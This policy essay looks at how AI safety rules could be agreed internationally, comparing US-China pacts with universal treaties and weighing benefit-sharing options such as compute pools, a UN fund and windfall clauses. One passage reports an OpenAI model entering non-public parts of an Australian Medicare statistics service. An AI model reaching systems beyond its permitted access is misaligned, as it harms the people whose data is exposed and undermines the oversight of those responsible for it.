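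But the arrangement works only if officials answer the call. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, adds that the arrangement leaves out companies, which will usually know about an incident before their governments do.

So far, the dialogue is weak evidence that fewer parties reach agreement faster. In six months, the two governments have produced a principle about military AI and a channel that may not yet be working. During the same autumn, much larger groups agreed on the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration. Those texts were easier to agree on because they required less of the countries that matter most. Speed seems to depend less on the number of parties than on how much each would have to give up. A two-party pact does let the United States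 and China exchange warnings that neither would be likely to send through the UN.

The channel between the United States and China does little for other countries. According to OpenAI, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Under the September agreement, the United States might alert China to an incident like this but would have no duty to tell Australia. The two governments could fix this by adding a clause that requires whichever of them sends an alert to tell the affected country too.

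### The case for universal agreement

The moral argument for all states agreeing together is about consent. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) points out that a few people in a handful of companies are making choices that may affect everyone. A pact between two governments would add only a few officials to that group.

If the United States and China accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in return for faster growth, people in Sierra Leone would face the same chance for a much smaller gain. In the IMF's model, low-income countries gain about half as much as the United States in percentage terms, and they start from far lower incomes. Sierra Leone's government could reasonably want a stricter limit on the risk.

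This argument is strong against an agreement that permits a risk and weaker against one that only forbids it. If two states only promise not to build something dangerous, Sierra Leone has little to object to. Universal consent also wouldn't guarantee safety, because a majority of governments eager for growth might vote for a loose limit.

Another argument is that if the two frontier states restricted their developers, a company might train its next model in a country outside the pact. Moving a whole laboratory would be difficult today, because a frontier model needs a huge data centre and the United States controls exports of the chips. Moving only the computing is much easier, and the November rule on rented chips reflects this.

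Inspectors may need access to countries other than the frontier states. An American company may own the chips in a Malaysian data centre, but inspectors need Malaysia's permission to enter. A pact that covered only American and Chinese territory would miss those chips.

Chip supply raises a similar problem. To limit the growth of compute, the two governments would need help from suppliers such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Washington can compel some of this help through its export rules, but a government that bears the cost of a limit it did not help set has little reason to enforce it carefully. The suppliers' help will also matter less if China learns to make comparable chips at home, though Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind".

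Finally, a small agreement could protect the states and companies that are already ahead. China objects to measures that would restrict its ability to catch up, and India could make the same complaint with better reason. The effect depends on the form of the rule. A ceiling on what any model may do would stop the leader first and let others narrow the gap. A licence that costs $50 million for each large training run would hardly affect Google but could put a smaller developer, such as Canada's Cohere, out of business. The two frontier states might also agree, perhaps for good safety reasons, to stop publishing the weights of their best models. Kenya would then lose its backup in case it was cut off from foreign AI services, while the two frontier states would keep their own models.

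All countries benefit from preventing a catastrophe, but prevention burdens some more than others, and only those in the negotiation can argue about how to divide that burden.

### How the answer depends on the spread of AI

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 200,000 advanced chips this year. The six G7 members other than the United States had about 79,000 between them in October 2025. If better methods halved the number needed each year, it would fall to 50,000 after two years, which those six countries could supply by pooling most of their chips. If the number fell by five-sixths each year, it would be about 5,600 after two years, and many countries and quite a few companies could supply that many without buying more. The table shows how this affects each premise.

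| Premise | If others need many years to catch up | If others need a year or two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only a few states can build dangerous models | True for the likely life of a pact | True only when they sign |
| Inspecting those who hold the most compute is enough | Mostly, if countries that host their data centres cooperate | No, because smaller data centres would be enough |
| Development would move outside the pact | A minor problem at first | A serious problem within a few years |
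| Chip-making states must cooperate | Yes, since builders keep needing huge orders | Less useful, because chips already sold may be enough |
| A pact protects those already ahead | Yes, if it restricts newcomers | Only if it stops others from catching up |
| People exposed to the risk should have a say | True | True |
| Everyone gains from avoiding a catastrophe | True | True |

The rapid spread of AI capabilities is a reason both to start with a few states and to include all of them. It leaves less time to negotiate with 193 governments, but it also shortens how long a pact between two would be useful. South Korea's best model is only about six months behind the best American one. Compute is still heavily concentrated, though, so a two-party pact could probably work for a few years. That would make it worth having, but a wider agreement would still be needed.

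### The American case against global governance

The Trump administration rejects international authority over AI but is willing to make agreements directly with other governments. Its case begins with AI's benefits. In Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that need careful management, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). On this view, a rule that slows AI down would do more harm than the problem it is meant to solve.

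IANS, which relied on White House pool reports, quotes Trump as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation. The second wording better fits the conduct of his government, which suspended two Anthropic models in June and reviews new ones before release.

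The case also rests on sovereignty. Michael Kratsios argued at the Security Council in 2025 that independent nations should cooperate instead of being managed by international bureaucracies. American voters can't remove a UN agency that regulates AI badly, as they could a president. The administration also thinks the American lead is a protection. Bessent said in November that US laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. On this view, a global rule that slowed American companies would make the world less safe.

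Parts of this are persuasive. Poorer countries also want AI to spread quickly, and a body that needed 193 governments to agree might block useful things as easily as dangerous ones. The accountability argument, however, works only for Americans. A hospital manager in Freetown can't vote out either a UN agency or the US president, but Sierra Leone does at least have a vote in the General Assembly. And the protection that comes from American leadership reaches other countries only if the US government chooses to share it.

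The American position also leaves China more room to lead. At the same meeting, Xi offered $20 million for regional cooperation in areas including digital technology. By July, according to Asia Times (2026), China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South. A government that receives help from China and refusals from the United States may come to prefer China's ideas about the rules.

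### Who would set a slower pace

The heads of two leading American developers want to slow frontier AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed American legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes this as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help.

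Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a different proposal at the end of November, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Few people outside the companies could check such a measurement on an unreleased model.

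Amodei's plan would let the US Congress and American regulators decide the pace of frontier AI development, while OpenAI's would leave it to the laboratories, so Kenya would have no say under either. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow. Amodei later called for binding legislation, which partly addresses this concern. But according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed that plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

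Whether other countries have to be involved depends on how long the slowdown lasts. The United States could impose a 90-day wait alone, because the best Chinese models are more than 90 days behind. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter, so this would probably require an international deal. Lifland would pause American research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, while Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". If Lifland is right about the time needed, even a deal with China might not hold for long enough, because other countries could catch up in the meantime.

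### What a slowdown would cost a country that is waiting

A clinic that cannot use today's AI to read X-rays because it lacks reliable electricity would lose little from slower frontier development. If a ministry needs three years to connect its schools, a one-year slowdown may not delay its pupils' access to AI. The harm would be greater if the rules also delayed cheaper versions of existing models or improvements in languages such as Krio, so a sensible law would exempt both.

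New medicines are different. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, nearly all of them in Africa. If AI eventually produced a treatment that halved those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about 300,000 more deaths. A year's delay in the models might delay the treatment by less, because clinical trials and delivery take up much of the time.

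A slowdown could still prevent more deaths than it caused. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of the world's people would kill about 820 million. Counting only the malaria deaths, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of that catastrophe by more than about 0.04 percentage points. If the delay held up enough other treatments to cause ten times as many deaths, the reduction would have to exceed 0.4 points. People who think a slowdown would cut the risk by several points should therefore accept the delay, unlike those who think the risk is tiny.

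Countries without frontier developers would also have more time to prepare. They could replace old encryption before the next generation of hacking models arrived, and call centre workers in Manila would have longer to find other work.

Malaria hardly affects Americans, so neither the AI companies nor American voters would suffer the full harm of a slowdown that delayed new treatments. Countries with the disease should therefore help decide how long any extended slowdown lasts. Some might want a shorter one than Americans do, and others might want a longer one because they have no other protection from AI's risks.

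### Starting with a few and adding the rest

The simplest compromise is open accession, in which a few states agree first and any other state may join on published terms. The small group can agree quickly, but countries that join later accept a text that others wrote, as Sierra Leone probably did in Paris. Giving every new member an equal right to propose amendments would help.

Under a framework convention, all states first agree on general aims and on how they will make decisions, and smaller groups then add protocols, which are separate treaties with specific duties. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a convention to share AI's benefits, reduce global risks, and make legitimate decisions about AI's future. A core group could adopt the safety protocol first, but the protocol should eventually apply everywhere. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, and higher-risk systems would need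 licences based on common standards. Only a joint international laboratory could develop very high-risk systems. States would prohibit anything that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safeguards existed.

Other protocols could cover access and benefit sharing. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that governments and companies are more likely to accept redistribution, and to honour it, if they commit to it before the gains arrive. A company can more easily promise a share of a trillion dollars it might earn than of a trillion it already has.

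Governments used this approach to protect the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained no limits on the chemicals that were destroying it. In the Montreal Protocol two years later, 24 countries and the European Economic Community agreed to halve their use of the main ones, called CFCs. The protocol took effect in 1989, after at least eleven parties accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and poorer countries had ten extra years to comply. Every UN member has since joined.

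The protocol's members can also tighten existing limits by a large majority, and the change binds all of them without another round of ratification. An AI protocol could update its list of dangerous abilities in the same way, which would suit a fast-moving technology.

The comparison with CFCs has limits. CFC makers could develop and sell substitutes, but no harmless substitute has the same abilities as a frontier model. Scientists can also measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Secret training runs can't be detected this way, so an AI protocol would need inspectors in data centres.

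The United States supported the ozone treaty but opposes global governance of AI. If an AI protocol took effect only when countries with two-thirds of the world's compute had ratified it, the United States could block it alone, because all other countries together hold only about 25%. A threshold low enough to prevent this would let the protocol take effect without the country that has most of the compute.

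Even so, the Montreal Protocol on ozone is a good guide to bringing in the rest of the world. China and India stayed out until richer countries agreed in 1990 to a fund that would help poorer ones pay to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, and both joined within two years. For AI, the United States and China should begin with a narrow pact on catastrophic risks and incident alerts, since they can act soonest. Other governments could meanwhile use the framework that Guterres has requested to settle their terms for joining, including amendment rights and a duty to warn any country affected by an incident. They should also bargain over money and access, much as states without nuclear weapons did when they gave up the right to build them in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power.

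## Trading access to AI for safety commitments

An AI version of the nuclear bargain would give access, money or compute to countries that accept safety rules. A country that builds no frontier models might have to inspect its data centres, check who rents large amounts of compute, report serious incidents, and turn away companies trying to escape limits in other countries. In return, it might get cheap use of hosted models, a share of a pool of chips, or a yearly payment.

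*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) examines this exchange in detail. It uses "benefit sharing" to mean efforts to widen international access to what AI produces. Besides securing safety commitments, reasons for benefit sharing include speeding up growth in poorer countries and helping them develop their own technology. These aims can conflict, because the countries that most need help with growth may not be the ones whose cooperation on safety the donor most needs.

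### When joining is worth the cost

A government has reason to join an agreement if:

value of membership − cost of compliance > value of staying out

A country outside a safety agreement still benefits when others obey it, so staying out can be worth a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that a pact among the frontier states would spare a poor country $20 million a year in harm from cyberattacks and other dangers, whether or not it joined. Joining would also give it private warnings worth $2 million a year, but would cost it $6 million a year in inspectors, an incident office and lost data-centre business. The table shows the country's choice under four versions of the pact, with amounts in millions of dollars a year.

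| Version of the pact | Value of membership | Cost of compliance | Net value inside | Value outside | Does it join? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety rules only | 22 | 6 | 16 | 20 | No |
| Rules, plus AI access worth 5 for members | 27 | 6 | 21 | 20 | Yes |
| Rules, plus the same access for every country | 27 | 6 | 21 | 25 | No |
| Rules, plus trade limits that cost outsiders 6 | 22 | 6 | 16 | 14 | Yes |

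Any transfer worth more than $4 million changes the result, as long as only members get it. If China made a rival offer of $3 million worth of AI services without asking for safety commitments, the pact's members would have to offer the country more than $7 million.

The trade limits in the last row also get the country to join, but they leave it $4 million worse off than under the safety-only pact, which it could decline without penalty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes both methods. Sharing AI resources could attract states that are behind in AI, and a certification scheme could require its members to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Dennis and colleagues warn of a worse version, in which a frontier state restricts a technology that would have spread anyway, then offers to lift the restriction in exchange for concessions.

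The states that pay also have to gain from the deal. Malaysia hosts data centres that a developer could use to avoid a limit, so its membership may be worth a great deal to the paying states. Sierra Leone has almost no compute, so its membership is worth much less to them, although it needs the help more. A pure trade therefore rewards bargaining power rather than need. Including the poorest countries would still be affordable. At $5 million a year each, 100 countries would cost $500 million a year, half of what the compute for a single training run could cost by 2027, according to an estimate cited by Dennis and colleagues.

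### The nuclear precedent

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. It also commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses, and requires those able to help to consider the needs of developing areas.

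The treaty does not set an amount of aid, and the IAEA's technical aid has been useful but small. The agency helps about 150 countries and territories, and in the early 2020s the target for its main aid fund was about €90 million a year, or roughly €600,000 per recipient. The money pays for cancer treatment, pest control, training and similar work. Few developing countries have gained nuclear power through the treaty. Africa's only working nuclear power station opened in South Africa in 1984, seven years before the country joined.

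The agency's members must pay for inspections through its regular budget, but they contribute to the aid fund voluntarily. Inspections, the promise that mattered most to the nuclear powers, therefore got more secure funding. Countries outside the treaty have also received some of the benefits, which raised the value of staying out. Pakistan never signed but gets IAEA aid. India never signed either and had tested weapons, but in 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted it from their restrictions on sales.

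Nearly every country joined anyway, probably more to keep their neighbours from getting nuclear weapons than to receive the aid. The treaty is therefore good evidence that states will accept unequal rules for security, but weak evidence that modest technical help persuades them. Dennis and colleagues add that the lasting inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states has become more contentious over time.

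The comparison is less useful for software. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to below 5%, while weapons need about 90%, so inspectors can measure how far a country is from a bomb. A general-purpose AI model has no such gap, because the ability to find flaws in a hospital's software is useful to both its defenders and an attacker. Inspectors can also detect missing fuel rods by counting them, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers AI versions of both the agency and the treaty, and relies on control of compute to make them work. Chips are the closest equivalent to enriched uranium, since they are scarce, physical and hard to make.

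Access to a hosted AI model can also be withdrawn much faster than nuclear power. A developer can close accounts within hours, whereas a country with a fuelled reactor can usually run it for a year or more after a supplier ends its support. This makes it easier to punish a country that breaks the safety rules, but gives the country less reason to rely on the access it was promised.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* describes a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe called "Chips for Peace", named after the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s. A coalition, probably led by the United States, would regulate AI at home and prevent the spread of high-risk capabilities. Its members would share benefits to "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation". Compensation is a better basis for the exchange than a vague right to technology, because a government can weigh it against the burden of complying.

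### Subsidised model access

The quickest benefit to deliver is cheap access to models that developers already sell. In January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month, or 9% of monthly GDP per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia.

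Governments could subsidize access to AI, or developers could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do. No leading developer had lowered its prices this way by early 2025, but OpenAI launched a cheaper plan in India that August for 399 rupees a month, less than $5. Access for 50,000 nurses, teachers and officials would cost $3 million a year at $5 a month each, or $12 million at $20. A frontier state could easily afford either amount, which would be a significant expense for a small country.

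Public subsidies have been tiny so far. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US export-credit bank approved nearly $8 million in financing to help other countries buy American AI, about $2 million a year. Such financing is politically easier than aid because it helps American sellers as much as foreign buyers, but loans still have to be repaid.

Cheap subscriptions mostly help people who already have a device, an internet connection and the skill to use them. Buyers in richer countries may also disguise their location to get the lower price. Part of the subsidy may be wasted if prices would have fallen anyway. Dennis and colleagues point out that market competition was already making models cheaper and spreading them widely.

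The reward also has to be better than what a country can get without joining. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could limit the danger by offering models one to three generations behind its best. But countries can already download open-weight models that are only months behind. An older American model would then be worth little more than the savings on server rental, about $350,000 a year for a very large model. To win a serious commitment, the offer would need to include newer models, much more computing time, or help using the models.

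An international buyer could get better terms than fifty ministries negotiating separately. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves badly. It would pool money from member states and development programmes, and work with local businesses and governments to find out what they need. If it bought from several developers, a clinic in Freetown could keep its service when one of them withdrew. It would still depend on American suppliers unless it also bought from other countries, and the US government might then deny it the best American models.

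### Shared regional compute pools

A country with its own share of chips depends less on any one developer. Participants at the Bridgetown summit proposed regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would set up the pools together, according to Xinhua. Nigeria made a similar proposal for Africa in October 2026, so that researchers could do work too large for any one country's machines (Whitehead, 2026, *Nigeria Proposes Pooling Africa’s Compute for Large-Scale AI Work*).

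Pooling existing machines wouldn't achieve much in Africa, because there are so few of them. Boyd Chislett of Cassava Technologies says that the continent has 20% of the world's people and less than 1% of its data-centre facilities (Tredger, 2026, *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions*). The shortage is real, although Cassava sells data-centre services and so gains if governments find it alarming.

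Neither proposal includes a cost estimate, but Chislett's figures allow a rough one. His company recently opened a site in Cape Town with 2,000 GPUs, a reasonable size for a first regional pool. He says 40,000 GPUs need over 100 megawatts, or more than 2.5 kilowatts each, so 2,000 would need about 5 megawatts. The prices in the table are assumed round numbers.

| Item | Quantity | Basis for the quantity | Assumed price | Cost per year |
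| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips, servers and networking, replaced every five years | 2,000 GPUs | Cape Town site (Tredger) | $40,000 per GPU | $16.0 million |
| Building, power supply and cooling, spread over 20 years | 5 megawatts | Chislett's power figure (Tredger) | $10 million per megawatt | $2.5 million |
| Electricity | 43.8 million kilowatt-hours | 5 megawatts, day and night | $0.12 per kilowatt-hour | $5.3 million |
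| Staff, repairs and internet links | One site | Assumption | $5 million | $5.0 million |
| Total | | | | About $29 million |

The founders would need about $130 million at the start for the chips and the building. Split among fifteen countries, the yearly cost would be just under $2 million each, not counting interest. If the site had to run on diesel generators, at $0.30 per kilowatt-hour, the total yearly cost would rise to nearly $37 million.

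Renting 2,000 GPUs at $2.50 an hour would cost about $44 million a year, so owning them is cheaper if they are busy at least two-thirds of the time. A single small country would struggle to keep so many chips busy, which is the best economic argument for sharing them. At sixteen chips per copy, the pool could run 125 copies of a very large open-weight model. If each copy served 100 people at a time, 12,500 people could use the model at once, which is plenty for a region's universities and health ministries but far too few for its whole population.

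A pool suits a safety agreement because members could apply the rules directly to the chips. They could verify users, log large jobs and refuse any that looked like an attempt to train a dangerous model. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could classify customers' workloads for this purpose, and that future chips might have built-in controls. Researchers don't yet know how well such controls would work.

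The host country would have power over its neighbours, since it could cut off their access in a dispute. The pool would also need engineers, useful data and, for most advanced chips, American export licences. Dennis and colleagues stress that one resource may be of little use without the others. Members could reduce these problems by splitting the chips between two sites and reserving part of the first budget for training.

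### The Global Fund for AI

In *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025), António Guterres proposes a fund to give every country a basic level of AI capacity. The Global Digital Compact had asked him to find options for voluntary funding, especially from companies and philanthropy (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*).

The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and concentrate on countries with almost no AI capacity, mainly the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. Over two to four years, it would help a group of them acquire basic skills, data, compute and models, and develop a national AI strategy, which 84% of the least developed countries lacked in 2024. Donors, UN agencies and representatives of the recipients would sit on its steering committee, and independent experts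 would assess the projects.

In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's yearly revenue, according to the United Nations. In July he promised to present recommendations soon, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. The fund was still a proposal in late November, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), and no donor appears to have publicly pledged money.

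If the fund raised the full $3 billion and divided it equally among the 92 countries in the three groups, each would get about $33 million, or $8 million a year for four years. That is twice the gap in the illustrative safety pact. The fund could instead build five regional pools like the one above and run them for four years for under $900 million, and spend the rest on people, connections and data.

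One idea for raising the money is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Reaching $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower one. The UN's model is a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. That sum is encouraging, but it took almost two decades to raise, and governments such as France's made the charge compulsory, whereas platforms that donate voluntarily could stop after one bad year.

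Announcements are also a poor guide to how much money will arrive. An African summit in 2025 resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund, twenty times the amount Guterres wants. According to the UN design, several recent funding announcements identified no clear source of money. UNCTAD suggests a global hub to coordinate technical help, modelled on the UN's climate technology centre. A hub would probably cost much less than a fund, but it couldn't buy many chips.

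The Global Fund is designed as aid rather than trade. It would pay countries according to their need and their progress in building capacity, without requiring them to accept limits on AI. It resembles the third row of the first table, where a country gets the benefit whether or not it joins the safety pact. Guterres is right to design it this way, because poor countries need a minimum capacity even to understand what a safety agreement requires of them. Frontier states could offer more than that minimum to countries that accept the rules.

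### A share of exceptional profits

Developers could also commit now to give away part of their profits, but only if AI makes them extraordinarily rich. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), which Cullen O'Keefe and others developed further in 2020, proposes a schedule similar to an income tax, in which the share a developer gives away rises with its profits, measured as a fraction of world economic output.

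Suppose a developer pledged 1% of its yearly profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of any profits above that. With world output of about $120 trillion, the thresholds would be $120 billion and $1.2 trillion. A developer with $100 billion in yearly profit would owe nothing. With $200 billion it would owe $0.8 billion, and with $2 trillion it would owe about $171 billion. That last sum would be about $240 for each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty.

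Cass-Beggs and colleagues think AI's productivity gains could be large enough to support far more redistribution between countries than has been politically possible before. The profit-sharing clause costs a developer almost nothing at first, so it will give Sierra Leone nothing in the next few years and perhaps ever. A developer could grow enormously but report little profit because it spends its income on more data centres. Shareholders may also object to giving money away, unless the promise binds the company before they invest.

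OpenAI used to have a similar rule, which capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a non-profit. In October 2025 it removed the cap, and the non-profit took about a quarter of the company's shares instead. Those shares may become very valuable, but the non-profit doesn't have to spend any particular amount abroad.

A later proposal, the AI Growth Bond, does not rely on a developer's promise. In the international version that Dennis and colleagues describe, a public body would buy shares in companies that supply or develop AI and distribute the dividends across countries. If AI put call-centre workers in Manila out of work and enriched its developers, the fund would grow just when the Philippines needed it. But the public body would first need money to buy the shares, and fast-growing companies pay low dividends. A $10 billion holding with a 1% dividend would produce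 only $100 million a year. Like the windfall clause, the bond would become part of a safety bargain only if governments agreed to share the money among countries that joined.

### Whether sharing spreads danger

Dennis and colleagues accept that some kinds of sharing could do more harm than good. More users means more potential attackers, and nobody can recall a model's weights once they have been shared. Sharing may also intensify competition. In some theoretical models of an AI race, a state that was too far behind to compete has more reason to race once shared technology narrows the gap. *Sharing the AI Windfall* raises the same worry about technology that recipients could use for weapons or for dangerous AI development.

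These are good reasons to be careful with weights and very large amounts of compute, but they hardly apply to money, internet cables or a tool that recognises crop disease. They are also weak reasons to oppose subsidies for hosted models that anyone can already buy, because an attacker who can pay $20 a month doesn't need the subsidy and the people who do, such as a nurse who can't pay, are unlikely to be attackers. Developers can keep their safeguards on hosted models and close accounts that misuse them. If training a dangerous model takes 200,000 chips, a pool of 2,000 isn't much of a danger either.

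Some sharing reduces the danger. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on satellite positions because a collision could produce debris that threatens everyone's spacecraft. Similarly, helping Kenya's banks repair their software would protect banks elsewhere.

### Dependence and broken promises

A fair exchange can become unfair once a country depends on it. In the second row of the first table, the country is $1 million a year better off inside the pact than outside. Suppose that after three years its hospitals and tax office rely on the donor's model, so that leaving would cost an extra $8 million a year. Being outside the pact would then be worth $12 million a year instead of $20 million. The donor could demand further concessions costing nearly $9 million a year, such as exclusive use of its cloud companies, and the country would still be better off staying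 than leaving, though far worse off than if it had never joined.

The remedy is to choose benefits that would last if the donor withdrew. Trained engineers, local-language data and chips that a region owns would last better than a free account. For hosted models, a contract could require the supplier to give a year's notice before withdrawing access and to let the country move its data to another supplier. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. A recipient can use that rivalry to get better terms, unless its first supplier has already made it promise not to deal with the other side.

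*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit sharing from power sharing, which significantly strengthens the recipient relative to the donor. Cheap access to AI is usually benefit sharing, while a vote on whether to release a model is power sharing. The United States will prefer to offer benefits that don't threaten its lead. A country that gives up something important, such as its own advanced AI programme, should also ask for some power, because benefits alone would leave it with no way to enforce the bargain.

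Donors also break promises to countries that have done nothing wrong. Only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues. In 2024 the United States launched a partnership with $100 million in pledges to widen access to AI in developing countries. Within a year, a new administration had closed USAID, the country's main aid agency.

Doubts of this kind can prevent a good agreement. Suppose a donor promises the country in the example $5 million a year for ten years if it commits to the safety rules for that period. If there is a 20% chance each year that the donor permanently stops paying, the country would receive about $18 million on average, instead of the promised $50 million. It needs more than $40 million to make up for ten years inside the pact, so it should refuse.

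Payment in advance largely solves this problem. The donor could put the money in escrow with an independent body, which releases it as the country carries out its side of the agreement. Vaccine bonds are another model, which the UN design suggests adapting for AI. Donor governments make legally binding pledges for ten to twenty years, and the World Bank sells bonds against them, so the vaccine alliance Gavi gets the money immediately. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. If a donor government later changes its mind, the children have already been vaccinated and the bondholders bear the risk.

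These arrangements work while the donor has something to lose from breaking its word. *Sharing the AI Windfall* points out that a state with a decisive lead in AI might eventually be able to ignore sanctions, treaties and military threats, and offers no solution. Other governments might then refuse a deal that would benefit everyone because they expect the leader to abandon it. If the leader did abandon it, chips and trained people already in a country would keep some of their value, but a promised share of profits might have none. Countries whose data centres, chip factories or inspectors the frontier states need should therefore bargain soon and ask to receive as much as possible at the start.

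## Building national capacity through partnership with a frontier state

Several governments have already made deals with the United States or China, though most of them offer money, minerals or political support rather than safety commitments. New India Abroad reported that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a congressional committee that the defining question about AI was who would control its industrial foundations and "who will be forced to depend on those who do". A partnership with a frontier state can reduce a country's dependence or deepen it, depending on what the country would still have if the partnership ended.

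### What each side contributes

In a full partnership, the frontier state provides chips, a data centre to hold them, access to models and training for local staff, and it sets security conditions. The conditions usually require the partner to screen customers, guard the chips and keep the technology away from the frontier state's rivals. They can also affect a company's other business. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, sold its stakes in Chinese companies and began removing Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

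Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* describes how the Gulf states bring energy and capital, while other partners bring minerals, memory chips or the machines that print chips. A country with none of these can offer land, customers or diplomatic support.

Many poorer countries could sell electricity. In 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a data centre in Kenya that would run on geothermal power, starting at 100 megawatts and perhaps growing to 1,000, in a country whose peak demand is about 2,400. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the first 100 megawatts would earn Kenyan power companies about $70 million a year, but Kenyans would have no more right to use the chips than anyone else. If the government received 5% of the capacity as part of the price, it would have about 2,000 chips. A regional pool of that size would otherwise cost about $29 million a year.

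### The American AI Exports Program

Donald Trump created this programme by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages that combine chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health or farming. The packages that the Commerce Department selects get priority for government loans, loan guarantees, investment and technical help. Each proposal must name its target countries, explain who will build, own and operate the data centres, and comply with American export controls.

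Only companies can apply, so a Kenyan ministry has to persuade a group of sellers to include Kenya, and the sellers may already have decided who will own the data centre. In February 2026 the administration said it would also bring partner countries' leading technology companies into the packages. For Kenya, that could mean a local firm running the data centre and keeping part of the income.

A ready-made package would spare a small government the work of making products from six suppliers fit together. But one part may be hard to replace without disturbing the others. Before buying, a government should ask the sellers to show the applications working with a different model.

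### What Pax Silica offers its members

Pax Silica is a US-led group that tries to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. It began in December 2025 with seven countries and had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Governments have signed three separate texts.

| Text | Signatories | What they agreed | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
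| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 25 by August 2026 | To cooperate on minerals, energy, chips, data centres and models | Non-binding |
| AI Opportunity Statement, June 2026 | 35 | To favour growth over strict regulation of AI | Symbolic |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | To protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure together | Political, with no treaty duties |

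The first text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, contains the main promise about access. Its signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. The declaration doesn't define a trusted partner, and it commits signatories only to try. In June 2026, six months after Japan and the United Kingdom signed, the US government barred all foreigners, including Japanese and British citizens, from two Anthropic models. That didn't clearly break the promise, which shows how weak it is. Singapore's digital ministry had described the declaration as non-binding from the start (MDDI, 2025).

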